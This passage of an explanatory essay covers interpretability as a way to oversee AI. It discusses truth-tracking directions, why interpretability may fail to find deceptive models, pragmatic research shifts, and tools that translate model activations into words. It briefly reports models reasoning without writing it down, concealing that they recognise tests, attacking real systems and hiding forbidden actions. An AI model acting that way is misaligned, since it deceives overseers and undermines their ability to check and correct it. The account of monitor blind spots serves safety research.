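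Others find AlphaZero encouraging because the method that extracted its chess concepts resembles methods that search a language model for a direction that tracks truth. If stronger systems have such directions, an overseer could see what a model represents as true without first naming everything else in it. But a model of human text also represents what people believe, so a direction that matches the truth on questions people can answer might track those beliefs instead. The overseer would then have a human simulator again.

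Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once thought that interpretability could make powerful AI reliably safe, but *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* explains why he changed his mind. His rough standard is a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he thinks that neither interpretability nor tests of a model's behaviour will meet it for superintelligence. The tools make errors, and failing to find deception inside a model doesn't show that there is none. He still wants to use interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch what the others miss. If two safeguards each miss 10% of problems and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 1%.

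In the comments on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one reader suggests that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything hidden in the rest. Another replies that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have studied.

In the invented example, this would mean letting the simple model make all the decisions it can and sending the rest to people. That would remove any harm that came from the untranslated feature, but it could also remove the reason for using the AI. Hand measurements of the retina recover only part of the network's ability to tell men from women, so relying on them alone would lose much of the network's advantage over people.

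### What interpretability teams now aim for

Practice has moved towards partial tools. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed to a study at Anthropic of how a Claude model behaves when it recognises a test. In that study, adding a direction to the model's internal activity had worked better than more complicated methods.

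Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It changed partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down, so reading what they write catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

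One of the new tools translates a model's internal activity directly into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

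When Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, so this tool has had some of the outside checking that the vault lacks. But an accurate rebuild shows only that the second copy could use the description. A person might take the same words to mean something else, as happened with "lack", the word that made chatbots give shorter answers.

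The *Jacobian lens*, another Anthropic tool, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present a preliminary new version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably picks out the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning, partly by filtering out words that look spurious. Because the readout consists of words, it suits familiar concepts such as "test" better than concepts people have no word for, and the filter might discard the only trace of such a concept.

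Amodei had set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's internal activity had become more urgent.
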